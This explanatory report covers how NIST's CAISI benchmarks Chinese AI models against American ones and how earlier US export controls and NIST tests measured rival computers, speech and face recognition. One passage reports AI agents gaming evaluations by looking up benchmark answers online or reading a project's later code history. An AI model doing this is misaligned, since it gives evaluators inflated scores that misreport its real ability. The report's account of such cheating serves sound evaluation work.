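# How NIST and the US Commerce Department Benchmark American and Chinese AI

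## What an AI benchmark measures, and which American offices set them

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models and publishes results. Since September 2025 it has also published comparisons of Chinese models with American ones. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), controls which AI chips companies may export.

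Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier (the most capable models yet released) depend a good deal on who does the testing. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model named V4. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, put it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own test results, as CAISI interpreted them, put it about two months behind. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, estimated that the model's reasoning trailed the frontier by roughly three to six months. Results can differ this much without anyone cheating, because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tasks and ran them with different software, and such choices affect scores more than a newcomer would expect.

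The disagreement raises three larger questions. What staff, money, data and legal powers would a standards body need to keep such comparisons current when the models change every few months? What would the tests show if the tester ran Chinese models on chips China can make itself? And what can the department learn from earlier government tests of a rival's computers and of competing commercial products?

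### Tasks, scores and scaffolds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest ones look like school exams. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts get right and most non-experts get wrong. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 hard high-school mathematics problems. Each answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, so guessing rarely works and a program can mark the answers.

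Other tasks need more elaborate grading. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a model from another Chinese company, describes several. In FrontierScience, a second AI model grades short written answers to science questions. SWE-Bench Verified gives the model 489 real problems from public software projects. The model edits the code, and its score depends on how many of the relevant tests the edited code passes. PortBench, which CAISI built, has the model rewrite a working program in a different programming language, then runs hidden tests on the result.

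A language model by itself only produces text. To repair a program, it has to open files and run commands, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly runs the model's commands and returns the results so that the model can act as an agent. CAISI uses a common type of scaffold called ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"). The model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the longer text and chooses its next step. DeepSeek tested V4 with its own framework, which provided a command line and a file editor and allowed up to 500 steps.

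On SWE-Bench Verified, *DeepSeek-V4* reports a score of 80.6% for DeepSeek's V4 model, but CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' and suspects that the instructions, the scaffold and the limit on text explain the gap. Under CAISI's conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%, seven points above V4. Comparing DeepSeek's figure for V4 with CAISI's figure for GPT-5.5 would make the two models look nearly equal at repairing software.

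So a tester who wants to compare models should hold the set-up constant, as CAISI does. But a constant set-up can still favor some models, because a developer may have trained its model to work with a particular scaffold, and the model may do worse in an unfamiliar one. The wording of the question can also matter. On mathematics, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that its developer had supplied. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, excludes agent tests partly because scaffold design and the configuration of the test environment raise separate problems.

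The other big setting is the limit on text, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words (Fortune, 2026). A model with a higher limit can reason for longer and try again after failing, so an accuracy score means little unless the limit is also known. DeepSeek found that the smaller version of V4 came close to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it could use more tokens to reason.

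CAISI sets its budgets in "weighted tokens" because writing text costs more than reading it. Each token the model writes counts in full. Each distinct token it reads counts as 23% of a token, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. Suppose an agent writes 150,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct tokens, but rereads so much at each step that its total reading comes to 10 million. Its weighted total is 150,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 442,000 tokens. That is within the 500,000 CAISI allows for a SWE-Bench Verified task and the million it allows for a PortBench task.

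### How a score goes bad

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data, and it can make a weaker model outscore a stronger one. Suppose model A can solve 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and model B can solve 50. If 30 of the tasks, with their answers, were on a web page in B's training data, B would get those 30 right from memory. Solving half of the other 70 would add 35, giving B a total of 65 and a five-point lead over A. Contamination doesn't require bad intent, since developers train on a large part of the public internet, where popular benchmarks are posted.

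Suppose instead that nothing leaked, but two years have passed. A's successor solves 99 of the 100 tasks and B's solves 98, a gap that luck alone could produce. On a harder set they would score 80 and 40. The old benchmark is saturated, which means the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

To fix contamination, the tester has to replace the leaked tasks with ones that developers haven't seen, while fixing saturation requires adding harder tasks.

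CAISI's results show how quickly a benchmark can saturate. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NIST published scores for seven models on the OTIS-AIME mathematics benchmark, ranging from 58% to 92%. In July 2026, the five models in the GLM-5.2 assessment all scored between 97% and 100%. The same five ranged from 42% to 80% on PortBench. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 therefore look about equally capable on OTIS-AIME (98.6% and 100%) but far apart on PortBench (42% and 78%).

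That contrast could mean that the Chinese models had seen the public tests, but saturation would produce the same pattern without any leak, because the mathematics tasks have become too easy for every model. A better comparison is between two software benchmarks. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by about 36 on PortBench, which isn't. Contamination would explain the difference, but translating a whole program may also be a different and harder skill than fixing a bug in one.

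Saturation is common elsewhere too. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models, and 29 of them showed high or very high saturation, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Age made a modest difference, with a rate of 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated. The more often researchers had cited a benchmark, the more saturated it tended to be, which is a problem because people want to see results on the well-known benchmarks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses the phrase "benchmark treadmill" for the need to keep making new benchmarks as AI progress saturates the old ones.

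Testers usually guard against contamination with a held-out benchmark, such as PortBench, whose tasks they keep from developers so that models can't have trained on them. Secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, and outsiders who can't inspect the tasks have to trust the tester. The tasks also become less secret with use, because to test a closed model such as GPT-5.5, CAISI has to send them through an online service that it doesn't run. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges this problem by labeling one of its sets of abstract puzzles "semi-private", meaning that a few third parties may have seen the tasks.

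A tester can avoid that exposure with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set by training, and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek (2026) released V4's parameters under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. CAISI downloaded V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without going through either company's service. It then repeated some of the developers' published tests to check that it had set the models up properly.

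Keeping tasks out of the training data isn't enough, because an agent with internet access can look up the answers during the test. An article by NIST staff on cheating in agent evaluations cites work by the company Scale AI, which caught models doing this. When Scale AI blocked the website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Users of SWE-Bench Verified also found agents searching a project's stored history for later versions of the code. Whether or not the lookup is deliberate, the score no longer reflects the intended skill, and a model that solves the tasks without looking up answers looks worse by comparison.

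### Training, inference and chips

Training sets a model's parameters. DeepSeek trained the larger version of V4 on 33 trillion tokens of text, then trained it further on particular kinds of work, such as mathematics and coding. Inference means running the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and chips use them to compute output one token at a time. Models use inference both to take benchmarks and to answer customers.

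Training V4 takes far more computation than running it on a test task. V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and inference takes about two. The first phase of V4's training, on 33 trillion tokens, therefore took roughly 10²⁵ operations (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion). A test task on which the model writes 500,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, so that first phase took as much computation as about 200 million such tasks.

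Training requires many fast chips, with fast connections between them, for weeks or months. Inference requires enough memory to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters, even though most are idle at any given moment. DeepSeek stores most of them in four bits each, so they fill around 800 gigabytes. One H200, a leading chip from the American company Nvidia, holds 141 gigabytes, so answering even a single question takes at least six. Answering millions of people at once, or letting thousands of agents work all day, takes far more. A shortage of chips can therefore limit both what a country trains and how much it can use the models it already has.

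Benchmark accuracy reveals little about the hardware a model runs on, because the same parameters give much the same answers on any chip that runs them correctly. Speed, cost and the number of users served can vary widely between chips. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200, so its scores show what the model can do on some of the best hardware in the world. They don't show how well China could run it on constrained hardware, meaning the chips a country can make or obtain under export controls. That question is especially relevant to V4. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*, DeepSeek worked with the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon to tune the model for their latest chips, and gave Nvidia no early access.

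### Who measures and who can forbid

NIST measures things and writes voluntary standards. In January 2026, it published a draft guide to running automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asked the public for comments and described the practices as voluntary. The guide covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result. The differences between DeepSeek's and CAISI's numbers arose at these steps.

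The NIST unit that compares American and Chinese models has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order of 29 September "to replace the term 'Artificial Intelligence'", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it. It has stayed inside NIST throughout and has had no power to regulate. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

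According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit leads assessments of the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems and of the state of international competition. It is also the industry's main point of contact in government, and it works with NIST staff to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A sceptic could fairly ask whether an office with that last duty should grade Chinese products. In the case of V4, CAISI's answer was that it had committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results. That is a good practice, although outsiders cannot examine the tasks in PortBench.

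BIS writes and enforces the export rules, a legal power that NIST lacks. A company needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to China, and BIS can refuse to grant one. Violators face fines and, in serious cases, prosecution. BIS bases its chip limits on properties of the chip, such as its speed, not on how well AI models do on tests. People can cite a NIST score when arguing about whether the controls are working, but the score has no legal effect of its own.

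NIST's lack of compulsory powers also affects the measurements. CAISI needed nobody's permission to test V4 or GLM-5.2. But for the capability tests in its July 2026 assessment, it used versions of GPT-5.5 and of two models from the American company Anthropic with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. If the American companies stopped cooperating, CAISI could still test the public versions, but those have the safeguards on and would refuse some of the tasks, making the American lead look smaller than it is.

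## 1970s to 2006: measuring what a rival's computers could do

CAISI could run V4 on its own servers because DeepSeek made the model free to download. During the Cold War, American agencies usually had to judge Soviet technology from a distance, and they needed luck to obtain any of it.

### A Soviet fighter in Japan

In September 1976 a Soviet pilot, Viktor Belenko, flew a MiG-25 interceptor to northern Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. The plane had a fearsome reputation, and CIA Director George Bush called its arrival an "intelligence bonanza". American experts studied it in Japan for three weeks. Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976) reported their conclusion that in many respects the plane wasn't very good.

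Western analysts knew the MiG-25 was extremely fast. Friction with the air softens aluminum at such speeds, and the American SR-71 spy plane used titanium to withstand the heat, so the analysts assumed the MiG-25 did too. They also assumed it had a modern solid-state radar. According to Make Tech Easier's *When Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko landed a top secret MiG-25*, engineers who took one apart found welded nickel steel, with titanium only on the leading edges, and a radar built around vacuum tubes.

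HistoryNet attributes the use of steel to the Soviet Union's lack of cutting tools and experience with titanium in the 1960s. The steel made the plane heavy, at 64,000 pounds with fuel but no weapons. A declassified American file in the Ford Library describes coarse joints and fasteners all over the surface. Orr's *How A Russian Pilot Defected with A Mach 2.83 MiG-25 ‘Foxbat’ Fighter* adds that the plane maneuvered poorly. Its speed was real, but the analysts wrongly assumed that the Soviets must have reached it the way an American company would have.

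Time described Belenko's plane as a crude, early version of a 15-year-old design, which the Soviets had meant for shooting down the B-70, an American bomber that never entered service. The vacuum tubes were therefore better evidence of Soviet electronics when the design was new than of what Soviet factories could make in 1976. The examiners also couldn't learn from this plane what later versions carried or how many the Soviets could build. They had to work quickly because Moscow wanted the plane back. Japan had the plane, but its defense chief, Michita Sakata, said that some American technical help was essential to examine it, according to another file in the Ford Library.

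### A number for every computer

Washington knew what American computers could do, but had to decide which ones Soviet or Chinese buyers could have. Through the mid-1980s, exporters needed explicit approval to send nearly any computer to a communist country, according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the Commerce and Defense departments. Then personal computers began selling in the millions, and Commerce began lifting controls on them in January 1985.

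In 1984 the United States and Japan made a joint arrangement for the fastest computers. At first it covered about ten named machines, plus any new model that could do more than 100 million floating-point operations per second (100 megaflops). Scientists use floating-point arithmetic for very large and very small numbers. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which rates computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

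CTP estimates how many operations a computer could do each second if its processors were always busy. It includes whole-number arithmetic as well as floating-point, and it adjusts for the length of the numbers. An exporter works it out from the hardware's specifications without running a program. For a machine with several processors, the formula is

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

where each TP is one processor's rating, fastest first, and each C is a discount for the difficulty of making processors work together. If they share a memory, C is 0.75. Four processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each therefore make a machine of 1,000 + 3 × 750, or 3,250 MTOPS. If they have separate memories and exchange data over fast channels, C falls as the number grows, to 0.60 from the 33rd processor, 0.45 from the 65th and 0.30 from the 257th. A thousand of the same processors would then rate about 353,000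 MTOPS, a little over a third of their simple sum.

The formula outlasted the limits that Commerce expressed in it:

| From | Limit | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers requiring security safeguards |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | Military and weapons-related buyers in China, Russia and similar countries |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in those countries |
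| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Buyers in those countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | The same |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | The same, under a new formula |

The limit for China rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, and industry still complained that it lagged. When Bill Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the supercomputer limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. By 1995 the display consoles on an American radar plane, which nobody thought were state of the art, used workstations of 172 MTOPS, close to the legal threshold for a supercomputer four years earlier.

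### A limit with a floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this haggling with a method that others could repeat. They began from three premises: some important military problems couldn't be solved well without very fast computers, hostile countries could use the answers, and governments could keep the computers from those countries. A limit made sense only if all three were true.

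If all three held, the right limit lay between a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the best computer that a country such as China could get regardless of American policy, either by building it or by buying a model too common to track. With a limit below the floor, American companies would lose sales without denying China anything. The ceiling was the computing power needed for the least demanding of the dangerous uses that required more than the floor. A limit above the ceiling would let China buy computers powerful enough for that military use.

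To find the ceiling, the researchers looked at about 700 computing projects in the US Defense Department. They visited some of the engineers, asked them for the least powerful computer that could still do the work usefully, and looked up its rating. The answer often depended on deadlines, since a computer that takes a week to break a code is no help if the message matters only today. One group of uses, including the design of sonar sensors and the processing of radar images, needed about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, including weather forecasts precise enough for military operations, started at about 10,000.

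The floor was harder to set, because no computer is completely trackable or untrackable. Goodman and colleagues considered how small a machine was, how many had been sold, whether dealers sold it, what the cheapest version cost and whether the owner could upgrade it without the maker's help. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of one system for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with the smaller version and add boards later, possibly without the company ever knowing. Goodman and colleagues judged that such systems became uncontrollable about two years after launch, which put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

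Chinese and Russian machines had little to do with it. The Soviet Union's most powerful series-produced computer, the ten-processor Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, ran at 94 megaflops. A faster Russian machine passed its state tests around 1990, but its makers built four and then ran out of paying customers. China's four-processor Galaxy-II passed state tests in 1992 at 400 megaflops. MTOPS and megaflops are roughly comparable, so the Galaxy-II was about a tenth as powerful as an American system that anyone with the money could buy.

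Both countries had tried to make up for slow processors by combining many of them, increasingly with Western chips by the 1990s. Goodman and colleagues expected both countries to stay at least several months behind American practice, and probably years behind on the more advanced systems, partly because chip makers gave their best customers technical details first and partly because software for many processors was hard to write. They based these estimates on published specifications, official test results and their own field research. American officials hadn't run a set of test programs on the Galaxy-II, and peak speed is a poor measure of how well a machine does real work.

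On these numbers, a sensible limit existed in 1995, between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The paper projected that it would not last, because the floor would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, above the first group of military uses, and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It urged the government to redo the exercise at least every twelve months.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer published a follow-up in 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They found that controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it had become hard to name one that was extremely important, that a rival was likely to pursue effectively, and that a limit on computers would seriously delay.

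### The auditors object

In January 1996, two months after the first study appeared, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. China and Russia were in the third tier, where the rules differed for civilian and military buyers, as the table shows. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Meanwhile, 17 American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million.

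The Senate asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to look into the decision. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) accepted that the Stanford study had been central to the decision but found two large gaps in it. The study offered no real evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could not be controlled. It also covered only American uses of fast computers, although its sponsors had asked what countries of concern could do with them. Goodman explained the second gap by saying that the government didn't systematically collect the data. A companion GAO report found that, except for nuclear weapons, officials still hadn't worked out how particular countries might use such machines or at what speeds.

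The ceiling was supposed to represent what a rival needed, but the researchers had estimated it by asking American engineers what they needed themselves. This was a serious flaw, since a poorer country may settle for a slower or cruder route to the same result. The MiG-25 should have prompted more caution about this. The Department of Energy did study foreign nuclear programs, but it finished in June 1998, two and a half years after the new limits took effect. It concluded that fast computers would help China's program most, especially if a treaty banned test explosions.

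GAO and Goodman and colleagues disagreed about the floor partly because they asked different questions. GAO checked for foreign availability, meaning whether a country can get a product of comparable quality from sources the United States doesn't control. It found that American companies' subsidiaries dominated sales abroad, that the few Japanese and European competitors worked under similar export rules, and that the computers Russia, China and India built themselves were probably limited. So China could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions. Goodman and colleagues had worried mainly about American machines that were sold through dealers and then resold. Both could be right, because China might have had no good foreign supplier and still have been able to buy a second-hand Silicon Graphics system.

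Nobody could say how often that happened. Agencies gave GAO no evidence that countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers past the limit. This is weak reassurance, because China had not allowed American officials to make follow-up visits, and a visit verified only where a computer was, not what its owner used it for. The administration also couldn't explain its thresholds well. It required a licence for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS even though it considered everything under 4,000 uncontrollable, and officials had no documents showing how they had chosen the 2,000 figure.

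The government replied the day after the GAO report. William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a Senate subcommittee that the policy was based on the premise that rapid technical progress had, "like it or not", undercut control of these computers (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998). When Commerce released the second Stanford study, its export bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, also defended the first, saying that Goodman's team had correctly predicted that machines above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. But the decision had depended on a much bolder forecast, that machines of around 7,000 MTOPS would be beyond control by then. Being right about 2,000 MTOPS does little to show that this forecast was also right.

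Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) was harsher. It called the system ineffective because a country could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster more powerful than any single machine it was forbidden to buy. It also considered MTOPS an outdated way to rank computers. In the early 1990s, clusters did well on work that splits into independent pieces, such as image analysis, but badly on weather models, in which every processor constantly needs its neighbors' results. Still, clusters were improving.

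### A new formula

By 2006 the government had come to agree with GAO about the metric. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that dropped CTP, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that CTP had failed to keep up with computer design and no longer met national security objectives. Ordinary processors had gained extra circuits for sound and video, which do huge numbers of operations on short numbers. CTP counted all these operations, so it overstated some machines' power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, whose processors apply a single instruction to a long row of numbers and which the bureau considered the most important for military work.

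The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of such operations per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second to get a rate, R. Each rate then gets a weight, W:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion operations per second. The weights roughly account for how much of its peak speed each kind of machine reaches on real programs. The bureau chose them after an analysis of military applications and a standard benchmark, High Performance Linpack.

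For example, a computer might have 1,000 non-vector processors, each doing four operations per cycle at 2.5 gigahertz (2.5 billion cycles per second). Each processor does 10 billion operations per second, so the computer does 10 trillion, or 10 teraflops. Multiplying by the weight of 0.3 gives 3 weighted teraflops, four times the new limit of 0.75. With vector processors of the same speed, the result would be 9 weighted teraflops.

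The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) tells exporters to add up all the processors only if they share memory or communicate over a specially designed network. If a standard network such as Ethernet links them, only the fastest single server counts. If the 1,000 processors in this example were split into 250 four-processor servers joined by Ethernet, the rating would drop from 3 to 0.012, far below the limit. Ethernet does slow some kinds of work, but it doesn't slow all work by a factor of 250. The bureau had in effect decided that it couldn't stop people from building clusters out of ordinary parts, and had written a formula that left such clusters uncontrolled. GAO's complaint about clusters therefore still applied.

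According to the guide, the government used a theoretical figure instead of testing the machines because an export rating has to be easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit. Tuning the software can double a computer's speed on some programs, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the same machine needed a licence. The bureau considered more complex formulas that included memory or network speed, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data. Later limits on AI chips use another figure from the specification sheet, Total Processing Performance.

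Foreign availability directly affected the new limit. The bureau said that 0.75 weighted teraflops took account of the clusters China had already built, and it used China's entries on the public TOP500 list as evidence.

### When the rival stays off the list

The TOP500 ranks the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year. Owners volunteer their results on High Performance Linpack, which times a computer as it solves a very large set of linear equations. Goodman and colleagues had used the June 1995 edition to count the machines above their floor, and found at least 250. The list was a good free source of comparable figures on foreign computers for export officials.

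China stopped submitting its fastest systems to the TOP500 list around 2021, after the United States had put several Chinese supercomputing organizations under export restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer*. Two of its most powerful machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, never appeared on the list, and outsiders knew of them from scientific papers that competed for a computing prize. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit. He said the omissions were meant to avoid American attention and didn't reflect a lack of capability. For about five years, the ranking understated China's supercomputing capability.

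China returned to the top of the TOP500 ranking in June 2026. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with Chinese-designed processors, at 2.198 exaflops, or 2.198 million teraflops, ahead of the American machine it displaced, El Capitan, at 1.809 exaflops. El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak, at 2.82 exaflops to LineShine's 2.74, but LineShine achieved about 80% of its peak on Linpack, compared with 64% for El Capitan. A peak-based formula like APP would have ranked El Capitan first if it gave both machines the same weight.

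LineShine also came first on HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, but it ran at less than 1% of its peak speed. It came fourth on HPL-MxP, which allows the shorter numbers common in AI work. LineShine has no separate accelerator chips, which make other leading machines much faster at such calculations.

The list used to show what China's computers could do, and one entry doesn't restore that. TOP500 (2026) noted in November that no other big system from China had been reported, and nobody outside China knows whether LineShine is typical of the country's machines or the one it most wanted to show. American companies are missing too. The Standard's *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* cites research which found that Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025, though most companies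 with such systems don't enter. If the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to base a limit on China's listed machines again, as it did in 2006, it would have only one recent leader, chosen by China, to go on.

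## 1987 to 2023: NIST's recurring public tests of competing products

Supercomputer owners run the TOP500 test themselves and choose whether to submit the result. NIST's tests of speech and face recognition were also voluntary, and NIST couldn't make anyone buy the winner, but it picked the test material and did the scoring.

Companies took part largely because buyers wanted a neutral comparison. NIST had already seen this demand with compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Federal agencies had bought COBOL compilers that handled parts of the language incorrectly, so programs were hard to move from one compiler to another. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* (Hogan, Carnahan and colleagues, 2001) reports that NIST's tests helped agencies choose products that followed the standard. Developers used the same tests to find their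 own mistakes.

### Speech recognition

NIST began supporting federal speech research in 1987, including the program at DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. NIST sent every laboratory the same recordings, the laboratories transcribed them with their systems, and NIST scored the transcripts.

The usual score was the word error rate. A scorer lines up the system's transcript with an accurate one and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the extra words (insertions, I). If the accurate transcript has N words, then

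word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a newsreader says the eight words "the central bank raised interest rates again today", and the system writes "the central tank raised rates again to day". The system has substituted "tank" for "bank", dropped "interest", and turned "today" into "to day", which counts as one substitution and one insertion. That makes four errors in eight words, a rate of 50%, although a reader could probably guess the meaning.

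From about 1992, DARPA's laboratories reported results on recordings of people reading news articles aloud. These recordings allowed well-controlled comparisons but had no music, background noise, telephone speech or unrehearsed talk. Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus recount in *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* that program managers generally moved on to harder material once systems had improved. In 1995 researchers tried their systems on *Marketplace*, a public radio program about business, and the lowest word error rate was 27%. This result encouraged the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies recordings to researchers, to start acquiring the rights to a large collection of radio and television news.

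NIST ran tests on broadcast news in 1996, 1997 and 1998. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) lists the lowest error rate as 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The recordings changed between rounds, so these figures are only a rough measure of progress.

IBM had the lowest error rate in 1998, but NIST reported that its lead over systems from a French national laboratory and Cambridge University was too small to be statistically significant. A ranking alone would have suggested that the American system was better than the two European ones, which the results did not establish.

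IBM's system, the most accurate of 1998, took about 2,000 times the length of a recording to transcribe it, or nearly three months of computing for an hour of news. NIST had a separate category for systems that took less than ten times the length of the recording. The best of these had an error rate of 16.1%, making about 19% more errors than IBM's system in a two-hundredth of the time.

Word error rate was also an imperfect measure of usefulness. NIST tested how well search engines could find stories in about 100 hours of news, using a score from 0 to 1 that rewards putting the relevant stories near the top. A University of Massachusetts team scored 0.567 with perfect transcripts and 0.508 with a machine's transcripts, so the machine's mistakes did fairly little harm. But test results could also understate the errors people would see outside the laboratory. ISIP, a university speech research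 group, estimated that performance in the field was two to four times worse than in the tests.

NIST also corrected its results publicly. It posted scores for telephone conversations on 5 April 2000. The next day it relabeled an entry from the company BBN as containing a bug, and within a week it had added corrected runs from BBN and AT&T and recomputed a combined score that depended on them. The results page lists each of these changes (NIST, 2000).

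### Face recognition

NIST began its face recognition tests in 2000. Companies sent in their software as compiled libraries, which a computer can run but a person can't easily read, so NIST could test a product without learning how it worked. The photographs, many of them police mugshots, stayed at NIST.

*Face Recognition Vendor Test FRVT 2018* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017), the plan for the 2018 round, set the conditions in advance. The software had one second, on a single ordinary processor, to turn a photograph into a template, a compact description of the face. It then had 25 seconds to search a million templates. At least 90% of operations had to meet these limits, and NIST didn't allow graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that speed up most AI work. The software also couldn't exchange data with anything outside the test, a rule that AI agents would break by looking up benchmark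 answers online. If NIST caught a company's software breaking this rule, it could stop testing all of that company's entries and publish the reason.

The ban on GPUs affected speed but not accuracy. In a 2017 contest that allowed them, the company 3DiVi submitted two versions of the same software, one that used a GPU and one that didn't. The two were equally accurate, but making a template typically took 0.15 seconds with a GPU and 1.12 seconds without one, slightly over NIST's 2018 limit.

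Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported on 127 algorithms. To measure progress, NIST rebuilt the 1.6-million-person database from its 2014 report and ran the new algorithms on it. The table shows how often the best algorithms failed to find a person who was in the database.

| What counted as a miss | Software from October 2013 | Software from June 2018 |
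|---|---|---|
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% (NEC) | 0.15% (Microsoft) |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% (NEC) | 0.23% (Microsoft) |
| Right person not found, with false matches held to 1 in 1,000 searches | 9.7% (NEC) | 1.6% (Yitu) |

Software from at least 28 developers now beats the best of 2013. The gains came from neural networks, which had replaced the older methods. Repeating the test exactly was useful because NIST's new photographs were harder, producing about twice as many misses at most settings. Comparing old scores on the old photographs with new scores on the new ones would have hidden much of the improvement.

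Yitu, a Chinese company, and SIAT, a research institute in Shenzhen, were both near the top. With 12 million people in the database and false matches limited to one in 1,000 searches, SIAT's software missed 10.7% of the people it should have found, Yitu's missed 12.4% and Microsoft's missed 15.8%. But when the software only had to rank the right person first, for a human to check, Microsoft's did best, missing 0.45%.

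The ranking also depended on how much time had passed between the two photographs. When they were taken two years apart, the Chinese company Megvii missed 0.94% of people and the French company Idemia missed 1.10%. When they were taken 18 years apart, Megvii missed 11.1% and Idemia 5.4%. A police force with old files and an airline with recent passport photographs could sensibly have bought different products, and there would have been no single answer to which country was ahead in face recognition.

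Yitu had already won the largest prize, $25,000, in the 2017 contest, which NIST ran for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The Russian company NTechLab won the two smaller prizes. *The 2017 IARPA Face Recognition Prize Challenge (FRPC)* (Grother, Ngan and colleagues, 2017) describes the task as matching faces from video against 691,282 portraits. Biometric Update's *Yitu Tech ranks first in ID accuracy at Face Recognition Prize Challenge* called Yitu's win a milestone for the Chinese AI industry.

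American officials seem to have used the results mostly when buying software. The 2010 round supported the FBI's purchase of a face search system. In 2018 NIST shared interim results with government partners and timed the second phase for the end of the financial year, when it needed results. After the 2018 report, Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018) included advice that organizations already using face recognition consider replacing their software or reopening the contract to competitors.

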